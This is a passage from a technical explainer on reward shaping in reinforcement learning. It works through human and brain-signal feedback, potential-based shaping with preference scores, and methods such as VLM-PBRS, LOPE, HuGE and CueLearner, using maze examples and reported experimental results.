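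In one task, the agent searched a maze for a treasure and could see only the parts it had explored. It got 10 points for the treasure and lost 1 for every step. On this task and a game of hide-and-seek in a maze, ratings raised the success rate by up to 30%, and the agent needed half the time to reach the level that the same algorithm reached without ratings. Ratings made little difference in a simple bowling game. The benefit in the treasure maze seems to have come partly from faster exploration. After two minutes, agents with ratings from the 15 participants who did best on cognitive tests were revealing more of the maze than agents without ratings, but the agents without ratings later revealed as much.

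The task reward also happened to make adding the score safer. The highest possible rating, +1, cancels the penalty for each step, so an agent that waits in a highly rated place earns nothing overall. If the task reward were 1 for reaching the treasure and 0 otherwise, the same ratings would make waiting far more valuable than finishing.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on the ratings alone, using an improved version of TAMER. Averaged over all 50 participants, the agent trained on both the ratings and the task reward did up to 40 percentage points better. This favours keeping the task reward, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the ratings-only agent also considered only the next rating when choosing actions.

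### Feedback from brain signals

People can also give feedback without pressing anything. When someone sees a robot make a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical signal that scalp electrodes can detect. In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) used this signal to label single actions as good or bad. The labels were correct only 55–73% of the time for most participants, where 50% would be chance.

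With labels this poor, they did not add them to the reward. Instead, they used them in three steps:

1. A small network learned from the labels which action was best in each state. The program asked for a label only when the network was unsure, and it trained the network again on labels that fitted its confident predictions.
2. For the first 20% of reinforcement learning, this network chose the actions. The agent learned from what happened, using the task reward alone.
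3. The agent then chose its own actions. Throughout training, it also copied earlier actions, but only those that had led to a higher return than it currently expected.

The labels affect where the agent goes but not the reward for any outcome. Waiting in the dead end would still earn nothing, however much the person approved of it. The third step also lets the agent surpass its guide, since it stops copying the guide's actions once it expects to do better.

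The method was tested on two simulated tasks. A wheeled robot had to drive round obstacles to a goal, which took 17–19 steps by the best route, and a robot arm had to reach round an obstacle, which took 33–41 steps. The task reward was 10 for reaching the goal, −5 for a collision and −0.05 per step. In most runs, agents with this reward alone struggled on both tasks. A distance reward worked for the driving task but failed in every run of the reaching task because the arm couldn't get past the obstacle.

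A scripted annotator first gave labels that were correct 60% or 70% of the time. At both levels, the agent solved the reaching task in most of ten runs, although the network that guided it performed poorly on its own. The two levels did not receive the same number of labels, however:

| Accuracy of labels | Labels for driving | Labels for reaching | Accuracy of the labels kept for extra training (reaching) |
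|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 70% | 450 | 300 | 88% |

The results therefore show that accuracy matters, but that more labels can make up for lower accuracy. The number of extra labels needed is roughly what statistics would predict. A label that is right 60% of the time is 10 points better than a guess, and one that is right 70% of the time is 20 points better, so it takes about four times as many of the poorer labels to be equally sure of the answer. It also mattered which actions the program asked about. When it asked about every action instead of only the uncertain ones, the guiding network's performance dropped by 55% with the poorer labels and 43% with the better ones. With the poorer labels, the final agent then did little better than one that had no guidance.

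The scripted errors were also easier to average out than many human ones, because correct labels outnumber random mistakes in the long run. If a person consistently approves of moving straight towards the goal, more labels only strengthen the network's prediction that the arm should push into the obstacle.

Six people then took part in the reaching task while electrodes recorded their brain signals. Each spent about 20 minutes providing data to train the program that read the signals, and 30 minutes giving feedback to the simulated arm. The guidance sped up learning for four of them. The program read the other two people's signals correctly only about 51% of the time, so their labels were too close to chance to train a useful guide.

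## Using the score as a potential

To avoid rewarding the agent for waiting in a good state, the program can reward it for moving to a better one and charge it for moving back. Ng and colleagues worked out the amounts that make this safe. The program gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for a step from s to s′ is

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping with a preference score as the potential, the annotator's answers determine how promising each state looks, and the formula uses those scores to calculate the agent's reward for moving between states.

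### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the potential of s₁ drops out. The same happens to every later state except the last. After T steps, the total is

γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(s₀)

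The first term is zero if the episode ends in a state with potential zero, and it approaches zero if the episode goes on forever and the potentials are bounded. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Because this holds on every possible path, the average total is also −Φ(s₀) when chance affects the outcome.

The bonuses therefore change the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the set of optimal policies stay the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that Ng and colleagues also proved that no other bonus that depends only on the step preserves the optimal policies in every environment. A different bonus may still preserve them in a particular environment.

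In the small maze, the cancellation occurs even when the annotator misreads the layout. Suppose the annotator judges squares by their straight-line distance to the exit, so that the exit has a potential of zero and every other square has a potential of 1.2 − 0.15 × distance. The potential is then 0.30 at the start, 0.19 in the top left corner and 0.90 at the dead end.

| Policy | Task return | Bonuses while moving | Bonuses while waiting | Total |
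|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the dead end and stay | 0 | +0.43 | −0.73 | −0.30 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Go straight to the exit | 0.57 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.27 |

Each step of waiting in the dead end earns a bonus of 0.95 × 0.90 − 0.90 = −0.045, a loss of 5% of the potential there. These losses eventually cancel everything the agent earned on the way in and bring its total bonus to minus the starting potential. The exit stays ahead by 0.57, as it would without a bonus. Multiplying all the potentials by ten would not change that lead.

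Walking in circles doesn't increase the total reward either. A step from the start towards the dead end adds 0.13 and the step back subtracts 0.17, so each round trip loses about 0.03 after discounting.

Comparisons don't determine the scores' offset or scale, but because of the cancellation, changing either one can't make waiting better than finishing. Raising the score of every square except the exit by a constant lowers every policy's return from the start by that constant. Doubling the scores doubles the starting potential, which is the same for every policy.

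Wiewiora showed in 2003 how a bonus that cancels can still help. Bahrpeyma explains that, for an agent that stores its value estimates in a table, training with the bonus is equivalent to starting each estimate at the state's potential and training without the bonus. This holds if the agent chooses actions by comparing their values, as most simple agents do. The potential serves as a first guess about how good each state is. The agent has much less to learn if the guess is good, but has to unlearn it if it is bad.

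### Paying for progress without the discount

It is tempting to drop γ from the formula and give the agent Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the plain increase in the score. The bonuses then no longer cancel, because

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The last term is a direct bonus of 5% of the next state's potential at every step, so it has the same dangers as any direct bonus. In the maze, waiting in the dead end no longer reduces the agent's total reward, so the agent keeps what it earned on the way in and ends with 0.56. This is more than the 0.49 it gets in total for going to the exit.

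*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for robots and calls it a "semantic trap". The proof assumes that an episode never ends. If reaching the goal ends the episode and the program also counts the goal as progress, the agent gets a one-time reward for finishing. In the small maze, this would make the exit best again. But the one-time reward has no fixed relation to the reward for waiting, so the designer would have to check each task separately.

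Their robot learns from progress labels instead of comparisons. People marked the key moments in successful demonstrations, and a program spread the progress between them from 0 to 1. A VLM learned from 35 million examples to estimate progress from several camera views, and a single demonstration adapted it to each new task. The robot's reward was

success reward + γ × next progress − present progress

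Tan and colleagues tested the discount on three tasks with a real robot arm. With the full method, the robot succeeded in 85.0% of attempts. Without the policy-invariant form, its success rate fell to 41.3%, and it learned to reach a "good-enough" state and stop. This is strong evidence that the form of the bonus can matter in practice as well as in theory.

Across all eight real tasks, average success was 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for training with a sparse reward and 9.8% for imitating 50 demonstrations. The abstract reports 95% success after about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of robot time. But in the paper's results table, 150 is the number of attempts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate, which would be about 76%. Training with the sparse reward took 183 attempts to reach 80% of its lower final rate. In simulation, the final rates were nearly equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%,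 and training with the shaped reward took 395 attempts instead of 560.

In the real tasks, the robot first learned from demonstrations, and a person could step in to correct it during training. The progress model also determined when the task was finished, using a progress threshold of 0.95. If it classifies a near miss as a success, the robot gets the success reward, and potential-based shaping preserves that wrong objective. In a separate test on 180 recorded attempts, the model classified 92.8% correctly as a success, partial success or failure.

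### Conditions for the guarantee

The proof holds only if the last potential is zero, so the program should set it to zero at any true end of the task, such as reaching the exit or falling over. A learned score won't automatically be zero there. Suppose the dead end is a pit that ends the episode, and the program sets only the exit's potential to zero. An agent that falls in after four steps keeps 0.95⁴ × 0.90 = 0.73, which is more than the 0.57 it gets for going to the exit.

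This kind of error can go unnoticed when it does no harm. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's progress scores as a potential and check the theorem on a task with three states. They try four sets of potentials, some wildly wrong, and the best policy never changes. In the set where every state has a potential of 1, the return from the start falls by 0.19, from 0.90 to 0.71, although the theorem predicts a fall of 1. The difference of 0.81 comes from the end state's potential, which the program had not set to zero. Here it only makes finishing more attractive. If the end state's potential were −2 and all the others were zero, the best policy would be never to finish.

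Time limits need different treatment, because the task isn't over when time runs out. If the program treats the cut-off as a true end and leaves the potential in place, an agent stopped in a state with potential 0.9 keeps a bonus of 0.07 when the cut-off comes after 50 steps, but 0.54 when it comes after 10. In the small maze with a 12-step limit, the agent keeps 0.49 by waiting in the dead end, which reduces the exit's advantage over waiting from 0.57 to 0.08.

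One solution is for the learning algorithm to estimate what the agent would have earned after the cut-off, including the later bonuses that cancel the leftover. Another solution is to set the potential to zero at the time limit. The agent must then be able to observe how much time is left, or it will receive a large deduction that it can't predict from its observations.

A preference score also changes during training, as new comparisons come in. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. The program must use the potential that was current when the agent left a state and the one that is current when it arrives in the next:

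bonus = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

Suppose new comparisons lower the dead end's potential from 0.90 to 0.20 while the agent is standing in it. If the agent waits there for the next step, its bonus is 0.95 × 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.71, so it loses the credit it received for going there. If the program used 0.20 for both potentials, the bonus would be only −0.01 and the agent would keep most of the credit.

Many algorithms learn from a store of past steps, and Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored bonuses. If the program recalculates both potentials in each stored step with the newest score, the original theorem applies to the stored data. If it updates only the potential of the arrival state, the potentials no longer cancel. Even the correct method gives the agent a series of learning problems with the same optimal policies but different values to estimate.

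### A potential from VLM comparisons

Müller and Kudenko's method, called VLM-PBRS, puts these pieces together. Its preference score comes from comparisons of single images. The program turns the preference score r into a potential with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into a fixed range:

Φ = 0.9 / (1 + e^−r)

A score of −2 gives a potential of 0.11, a score of 0 gives 0.45, and a score of 2 gives 0.79. The potential stays below 0.9, and therefore below the goal reward of 1.

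This limit makes learning easier, though the theorem doesn't require it. With the straight-line potentials above, the last square before the exit has a potential of 1.05. Stepping onto the exit then earns 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so the agent gets a negative reward when it succeeds. Finishing is still optimal, because waiting earns less in the long run, but the agent has to learn that from a misleading signal. With a limit of 0.9, the final step always earns at least 0.1.

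The sigmoid compresses differences between large scores. For example, scores of 6 and 8 give potentials of 0.898 and 0.900. With γ at 0.99, the agent receives a bonus of −0.007 for moving from the first state to the second and −0.009 for staying put, so the bonus barely favors progress over waiting.

Müller and Kudenko used small VLMs, with 16 billion parameters for one set of tasks and 8 billion for the other, each running on a single graphics processor. A single prompt asked the VLM to describe what the two images had in common, explain how they differed with regard to the goal, and choose between them. One batch of 20 pairs every 4,000 steps comes to about 5,000 questions per million training steps. In a separate test of batch sizes, 5 pairs per batch gave the poorest results, while 10, 20 and 40 did about equally well.

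The experiments covered four Meta-World tasks and three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. The task reward was 1 for every step with the object in its goal position, and episodes always ran to a time limit of 500 or 280 steps. Reaching the goal early could therefore bring a total reward of nearly 100, far more than any potential below 0.9. These results are weak evidence about tasks like the maze, which gives a reward of 1 only once.

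To measure the VLMs' accuracy, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from successful runs and asked the VLMs about every pair in both orders. A VLM that always chose the same position would be right 49.5% of the time. The table shows the VLMs' accuracy alongside the training results from five runs per task.

| Task | VLM accuracy | Learning with VLM-PBRS |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Close to optimal within 200,000 steps |
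| Open a window | 54.7% | Close to optimal within 200,000 steps |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better than sparse reward |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than sparse reward |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Better than sparse reward, but slower and less reliable than in Meta-World |
| Turn a burner knob | 70.2% | Same as the microwave |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Same as the microwave |

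With the sparse reward alone, many runs never reached the goal and so never improved, while runs that reached it by chance soon learned the task. VLM-PBRS beat this baseline on every task, and on the button task it also beat a handwritten dense reward.

The most useful comparison is with *RL-VLM-F*, whose score Müller and Kudenko added directly to the sparse reward. This direct bonus did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. The two methods differed mainly in whether they used the score as a direct bonus or as a potential, so the result favours the potential. A smaller weight on the direct bonus might have narrowed the gap.

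Labels with an accuracy of 55% still helped, partly because of the type of error. In Meta-World, the VLM chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, and in 94% on the window task. Because the program shows each pair in random order, this bias favours neither image in the long run. It makes many answers uninformative, but the rest can still favour the correct image.

Label accuracy does not explain the differences in learning speed between tasks, however. The kitchen tasks had the most accurate labels, but learning was slower, probably because they were harder to explore. Isolating the effect of accuracy requires comparing runs on the same task.

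### Do wrong labels only slow learning?

Müller and Kudenko argue that inaccurate labels reduce the gain in speed without making the learned policy worse. Hounwanou and colleagues similarly claim that a poor potential "can only slow learning". This follows from the theorem for optimal policies, but the theorem does not cover the policy a neural network finds in a limited number of steps. If a misleading potential raises the training needed from one million steps to ten million, stopping at two million produces a failed policy.

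Müller and Kudenko tested how label accuracy affects learning on the door task. They replaced the VLM with a scripted annotator that had access to the distances between the gripper, the door handle and the goal, and they made a fixed share of its answers wrong. Over 20 runs at each accuracy level, agents learned faster with more accurate labels, and the gains began at 60% accuracy. When more than half of the labels were wrong, the agents tended to do worse than the sparse baseline early in training.

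The agents eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong, and Müller and Kudenko report that all the shaped runs outperformed the sparse baseline. The runs with wrong labels started poorly, so this can be true only if they began behind the baseline and finished ahead of it. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping made exploration more efficient even though it pointed away from the goal.

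Wiewiora's result offers a possible reason. VLM-PBRS potentials are always positive, so the bonus works like setting the agent's initial value estimates too high. The agent lowers its estimates for the actions it tries, which leads it to try others. Wrong labels would still produce this effect. Müller and Kudenko had earlier found that adding a constant to a potential affects how well neural networks learn, although it doesn't change the optimum. A run with the same potential for every state would separate the benefit of positive potentials from that of the annotator's answers.

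The door experiment supports the claim that an agent can recover from wrong labels, but the conditions were favourable. Some agents with the sparse reward already found the goal by chance, so an agent with wrong labels could discover its mistake. The errors were also random at every error rate between 0% and 100%, unlike those of an annotator who always favours the dead end.

### Turning other advice into a potential

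Some advice is about actions, such as "go up here", and doesn't give each state a value. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward of this kind into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. A designer could then write whatever bonus seemed natural and still keep the guarantee.

Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Potentials that depend on actions carry this risk because the bonuses then sum to minus the potential of the starting state and first action, so the total differs from one first action to another.

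Suppose the advice in the maze assigns a potential of 0.6 to going up from the start and 0.1 to going right. An agent that goes straight to the exit gets a bonus of 0.57 − 0.6 = −0.03, while one that wastes a step to the right and comes back gets 0.51 − 0.1 = 0.41. The bonus therefore favours the action with the lower potential. Wiewiora fixed this by correcting the learned values for the potential before choosing an action.

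Behboudian and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2022, called Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, or PIES. The agent estimates the future task reward and the future advice separately, and the program adds them only when choosing an action:

value for choosing = task value + ζ × advice value

The weight ζ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. With C at 1,000, it is 0.5 after 500 episodes. Once ζ is zero, the agent chooses actions by the task reward alone, so the advice can't affect the final optimum. A direct preference score could serve as the advice without being converted into potentials.

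Like any fading bonus, this one may fade too early. C has to be large enough for the agent to find the exit while the advice still influences it, and small enough to leave time for learning after the advice has faded.

### When a potential helps too little

A potential that measures progress along the corridors helps from the first step. If the potential is 0.9 times the share of the correct route covered, the first step up earns a bonus of 0.07. But with the straight-line potential, the agent earns bonuses for walking into the dead end, and the bonuses do little to get it out.

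Taking one step back out gives a bonus of 0.95 × 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.19, while waiting gives −0.045. By the time the agent has returned to the start and climbed to the top left corner, its total bonus is 0.49 lower than that of an agent that waited. In the long run, the two totals become equal if neither agent reaches the exit. Only the task reward therefore makes leaving worthwhile, and an agent that has never received it has no reason to leave.

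This is the main objection to requiring policy invariance in tasks that are hard to explore. Forbes and colleagues provide the nearest evidence, from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are extremely sparse. They compared a curiosity bonus with three policy-invariant versions of it, including PIES. None of the three did better than the unmodified bonus.

The other two versions give the agent its bonuses and subtract them later, either after a fixed delay or at the end of the episode. Because later rewards count less, the deduction has to be larger than the bonus. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a deduction of 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. Deductions this large are correct in theory but very hard for a network to learn from, which may explain part of the failure in long episodes.

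Forbes and colleagues propose a less restrictive method, ADOPS. It adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change which action is best for the task, and only enough to prevent that change. The total bonus may therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping rules out. ADOPS did better than the unmodified curiosity bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But it uses the agent's estimates of future reward to determine which action is best, and in a maze whose exit the agent has never reached, those estimates contain no information about the route. Its guarantee also assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

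Bahrpeyma describes another extension, by Lidayan and colleagues (2025), that makes the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced, not only its current state. If that potential is bounded and only rises during training, the agent's best policy under the bonus eventually comes within any chosen margin of the task optimum. This lets the bonus reward learning something new, though the guarantee is weaker.

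The evidence from *Montezuma's Revenge* doesn't transfer directly to preference scores. A curiosity bonus only encourages the agent to go somewhere unfamiliar, while an accurate preference score also indicates which way to go. In a deceptive maze, a potential based on the preferences of an annotator who understands the corridors could work well where a curiosity bonus converted to a potential fails. If the annotator prefers the dead end, the potential still doesn't change the optimal policy, but the agent has to find the exit without its help.

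## Guiding exploration with preferred attempts and goals

A program can also use an annotator's answers to choose where the agent explores, without adding a preference score to the task reward. In the small maze, if an annotator prefers attempts that climb the left-hand corridor, the agent can return there and continue exploring. If the agent learns only from the task reward, a mistaken preference wastes exploration but doesn't reward the agent for reaching the dead end. Some methods that guide exploration also let preferences affect the reward the agent learns from.

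### Copying the best attempts

LOPE, the method in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, keeps the eight best attempts so far and pulls the policy towards them. Wang and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. The agent makes a batch of attempts with its present policy.
2. A reward update changes the policy to increase its task return.
3. A guidance update changes the policy again, so that its attempts become more like the eight stored ones.
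4. The annotator compares each new attempt with the stored ones, and the program keeps the best eight of them all.

Both updates have the same limit on how far they may change the policy. While every attempt fails, the reward update has no successes to learn from, so all learning comes from the guidance update. Once some attempts succeed, the reward update makes those successes more likely.

The guidance update needs a measure of how different two attempts are. Wang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the places where two attempts spent their time. It starts from a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two states. If s and s′ are states picked at random from the new attempt, and u and u′ are states picked at random from a stored one, the distance is

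d = average k(s, s′) − 2 × average k(s, u) + average k(u, u′)

Strictly, this is the square of the MMD. If the two attempts visit the same states equally often, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero. As the attempts become less alike, the middle average shrinks and the distance grows.

Suppose that in the small maze, each square's similarity to itself is 1, and the similarity between two squares halves with each square of distance, counting across and up. The stored attempt consists of the start and the square above it. The averages include each square's similarity to itself.

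| New attempt | Similarity within it | Similarity to the stored attempt | Similarity within the stored attempt | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, then up | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Start, then stay | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Start, then right | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

All three attempts have a task return of 0, but we can still rank them by their distance from the stored attempt. This also works for attempts that share no squares with the stored one, because nearby squares still count as similar. However, the distance ignores the order of the squares, so an attempt that visited the same squares in reverse would also have a distance of zero.

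LOPE measures the distance for each attempt separately and then averages the distances. Early in training, most steps happen near the start, so if LOPE pooled all the steps first, a single attempt that got further would hardly affect the result.

### Why the guidance is a shaped reward

The guidance update tries to minimize the average distance. Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing this distance is equivalent to penalizing the agent, at every step, by the average distance of the attempts that contain that step. In the example, the penalty is 0 for going up from the start, 0.25 for staying and 0.375 for going right. Negating these penalties gives rewards that an ordinary learning algorithm such as PPO can train on.

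LOPE therefore avoids learning a separate score model, but it still shapes the reward, and its guidance reward lacks the form that ensures policy invariance. Both updates favour the same behaviour if the eight stored attempts are fast routes to the exit, but they conflict throughout training if the annotator keeps ranking attempts that end in the dead end above attempts that reach the exit.

A larger task reward may not settle that conflict in LOPE. LOPE limits how far each update can move the policy, so multiplying the task reward by 100 doesn't let the reward update move it any further. When a bonus is instead added directly to the task reward, raising the reward for the exit from 1 to 100 can make it outweigh the bonus.

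### How LOPE performed

Wang and colleagues tested LOPE on four tasks with sparse rewards, with ten runs of each:

- **Key, door and treasure.** In a grid of 26 by 36 squares, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure within 240 steps. It received 200 for the treasure and nothing for anything else.
- **HalfCheetah and Hopper.** These two simulated running robots received a reward only after moving a set distance from their starting point.
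- **Ant maze.** A simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk and then find its way through an E-shaped maze, with a reward only at the target.

LOPE learned fastest on all four tasks. In the grid, PPO and a method that imitates the agent's own past successes went a long time without learning even to fetch the key and open the door. PPO with a count-based bonus found the treasure but learned more slowly than LOPE. In the ant maze, PEBBLE, which trains on a score learned from comparisons, never received a positive reward.

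Wang and colleagues then removed the updates one at a time on the grid task. Without the guidance update, the agent never found the treasure. Without the reward update, it found the treasure but was slow to learn the best route. The preferences were therefore enough to get the agent to the treasure, and the task reward helped it repeat the success.

The agent was also trained with 10%, 20% or 30% of the preferred attempts mislabelled. It did best when every label was correct. This test doesn't show what would happen if an annotator consistently preferred the wrong corridor.

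Wang and colleagues derived the preferences from milestones they chose for each task, not from human judgments of the attempts. In the grid, the milestones were the key, the door and the entrance to the treasure room, and attempts that ended nearer the goal in fewer steps ranked higher. In the ant maze, they were two corners and the target, so the preferences relied on prior knowledge of the route. The experiments don't compare LOPE with PPO given a one-time bonus at each of the same milestones, so one can't tell how much of the improvement came from LOPE and how much from the milestones.

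The comparison with PEBBLE has a similar problem. LOPE's stored attempts show where the agent should be, including its coordinates in the maze, while PEBBLE's agent receives only a number for each step. Wang and colleagues see this as a strength of LOPE, and for mazes it probably is. But it means LOPE's lead shows the value of copying positions, and that lead might shrink in tasks where position is a poor measure of progress.

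In a further test on HalfCheetah and Hopper, which scored the trained agents with the usual detailed rewards for those robots, LOPE gradually approached the score of PPO trained directly on those rewards. This is less surprising given that the preferences favoured attempts that covered more distance with less effort, and the usual rewards also increase with speed and decrease with effort.

LOPE would also be a lot of work for a human annotator. In the grid, comparing 8 new attempts with 8 stored ones takes 64 comparisons per batch. The batches of 20 used for HalfCheetah and Hopper take 160, and the batches of 30 used for the ant maze take 240. Wang and colleagues compare fewer attempts as training goes on. Comparing each new attempt first with the weakest stored one would save more, since an attempt that loses can't enter the top eight. In the grid, a batch with no improvement would then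 take 8 comparisons.

### What LOPE's guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the policy improves in one round:

improvement ≥ Δ / (1 − γ) − 2βγε₁ / (1 − γ)² − √(2δ) × γε₂ / (1 − γ)²

Here Δ is how much better actions from the preferred attempts are than the policy's average action, assuming the agent then follows its current policy. β measures how far the new policy still is from the preferred behaviour, and δ is the limit on each update. ε₁ and ε₂ are the largest advantages, in absolute value, of any action under the preferred behaviour and the current policy, respectively.

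The bound assumes that Δ is above zero, meaning that the preferred attempts are better. As evidence, Wang and colleagues point out that the policy stayed far from the stored attempts until late in training, but this distance shows only that the attempts were different. The assumption is also hard to satisfy in a sparse task. If the current policy almost never reaches the treasure, it earns almost nothing whatever the next action is, so Δ is close to zero when the agent most needs guidance.

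Even with good preferences, the bound guarantees little. With γ at 0.99, as in the experiments, the first term is 100 × Δ and the last is 9,900 × √(2δ) × ε₂. Since Δ can't be larger than ε₂, the right-hand side can be positive only if δ is below about 0.00005, but 0.01 is a common setting for this kind of update. The theorem shows that good preferences raise the worst case, but at ordinary settings it doesn't rule out a round that makes the policy worse, so the case for LOPE depends on its experiments.

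### Choosing where to explore from

In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that a reward does two jobs. It determines which behaviour is best, and it guides the agent while it searches for that behaviour. Their method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), uses comparisons only for the search:

1. The annotator sees two states that the agent has reached, along with the goal, and picks the one closer to the goal.
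2. A model called the goal selector learns from these answers to estimate each state's distance f from the goal.
3. The program picks a state the agent has already reached, favouring those with a small f. The agent goes there and then moves at random for a while.
4. The policy learns from the recorded steps by hindsight relabelling, which treats each attempt as a success at reaching the places it passed through.

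The policy takes a destination as one of its inputs. If an attempt climbs three squares from the start, its first step becomes a training example of how to get one, two or three squares up. This training doesn't use the annotator's answers. After training, the experimenter gives the policy the real goal as its destination.

In step 3, the chance of picking a state is proportional to e^(−αf), where α sets how strongly the goal selector influences the choice. Suppose the annotator in the small maze judges by straight-line distance, and the program chooses among three squares. The estimated distances are 2 for the dead end, 6 for the start and 6.7 for the top left corner.

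| α | Dead end | Start | Top left corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

With α at 0.5, the agent wastes most of its exploration in the dead end but still sets out from the corner about once in 13 attempts, so it can eventually find the rest of the route. With α at 1, the frequency falls to about once in 110. A bad annotator therefore slows exploration, and the delay grows steeply with trust in the annotator's answers.

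Torne and colleagues say that the policy learns unbiased paths whatever the quality of the feedback. This holds for the destinations, but it is less clear that the routes are unbiased. Relabelling teaches the policy the route the agent took, which may have been roundabout, and the annotator's answers influence which routes are recorded.

HuGE also requires the task to be reaching a particular state. It has no direct way to represent that one goal is worth 2 and another 10, or that a collision is bad.

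### Results in mazes and on robot arms

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE in simulation on two navigation tasks and four tasks with robot arms, with four runs of each. A scripted annotator compared states using a reward function written for each task. The table shows the average distance from the goal at the end of training. Each task has its own scale, so figures can only be compared within a row.

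| Task | HuGE | Hindsight relabelling without guidance | PPO on a score learned from comparisons | PPO on the scripted annotator's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Push a puck round two walls | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Open three things in a kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
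| Build a small castle | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

The most informative comparison is between HuGE and hindsight relabelling without guidance, because both train the policy in the same way. In the large maze, guidance reduced the final distance from 29.6 to 0.8. HuGE also did better in the comparison with a learned score, but the learning algorithm differed there too.

In the two navigation tasks, PPO trained on the scripted annotator's own reward did as well as HuGE, or nearly so. This suggests that the reward, and hence the scripted annotator, took the walls into account. So these mazes, like LOPE's, test guidance from an annotator who understands the layout. HuGE's advantage over PPO with that reward was clearest in the two building tasks, where the robot has to place several blocks correctly.

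In the four-room task, Torne and colleagues also tested a less accurate annotator by adding random noise to the distances it compared. The noise had a typical size of 1, and the start was about 1.6 from the goal. The goal selector then favoured three places, only one of which was the real goal. HuGE explored from all three and still learned to reach the goal, though it took longer. In another test, they stopped training the goal selector before the agent had seen the last rooms. The agent still reached them because it kept exploring at random and the program occasionally sent it towards the final goal.

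On the same task, asking for five comparisons at a time worked about as well as asking for 20 or 100, while asking for one at a time was much worse. Asking more often used more labels but fewer training steps. That favours asking often on a real robot, where movement is slow, and less often in a fast simulator.

For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues also collected 2,678 answers from 109 people in 13 countries. They suggested that each person give 30 answers, which took less than two minutes on average. The agent trained on these answers did better than agents trained on scripted answers or on 1,670 answers from four people. Torne and colleagues conclude that more varied annotators do no harm, though the larger group also gave 60% more answers. The participants knew the research team and had seen a video of the finished task, so they knew what progress looked like.

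HuGE also trained a real LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm, from camera images. The robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 answers, over 20 hours of training according to the main text and about 30 according to the appendix. It learned to draw the letter U with 150 answers in 6 hours. In both cases, the policy and the goal selector started from five imperfect demonstrations. No other method ran on this robot, so these experiments show that the procedure is feasible but not how much the comparisons contributed.

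*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) removes the need for resets, such as having a mechanism put objects back after each pick-and-place attempt. Its method, GEAR, uses human comparisons to pick intermediate goals and learns by relabelling. In simulation, it learned more efficiently than earlier reset-free methods and a method that used the preferences as a reward.

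### Telling the agent which way to turn

Annotators can also give relative feedback, which says how to improve an action, for example "more to the left". This is about as easy to give as a comparison of two attempts, and it directly suggests a better action. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2025) uses relative feedback to guide a four-legged robot to a goal 5 to 15 metres away. The robot senses obstacles with a laser scanner. It earns 10 points when it arrives, loses 10 if it hits something, and gets nothing for any other step.

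Before reinforcement learning begins, the annotator labels random actions as correct, too far clockwise or too far anticlockwise. A feedback model learns to predict these labels. In every second episode, the agent proposes a direction, and the model adjusts it repeatedly until the adjustments become small or the model has made the maximum number allowed. The robot then moves in the adjusted direction. The guidance stops after a fixed number of episodes.

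The agent uses Q-learning, which can learn from actions the agent did not choose. The feedback model supplies useful experience, but the agent still records the task reward for each step. If the model steers the robot into a wall, the agent learns that the move carries a penalty of 10.

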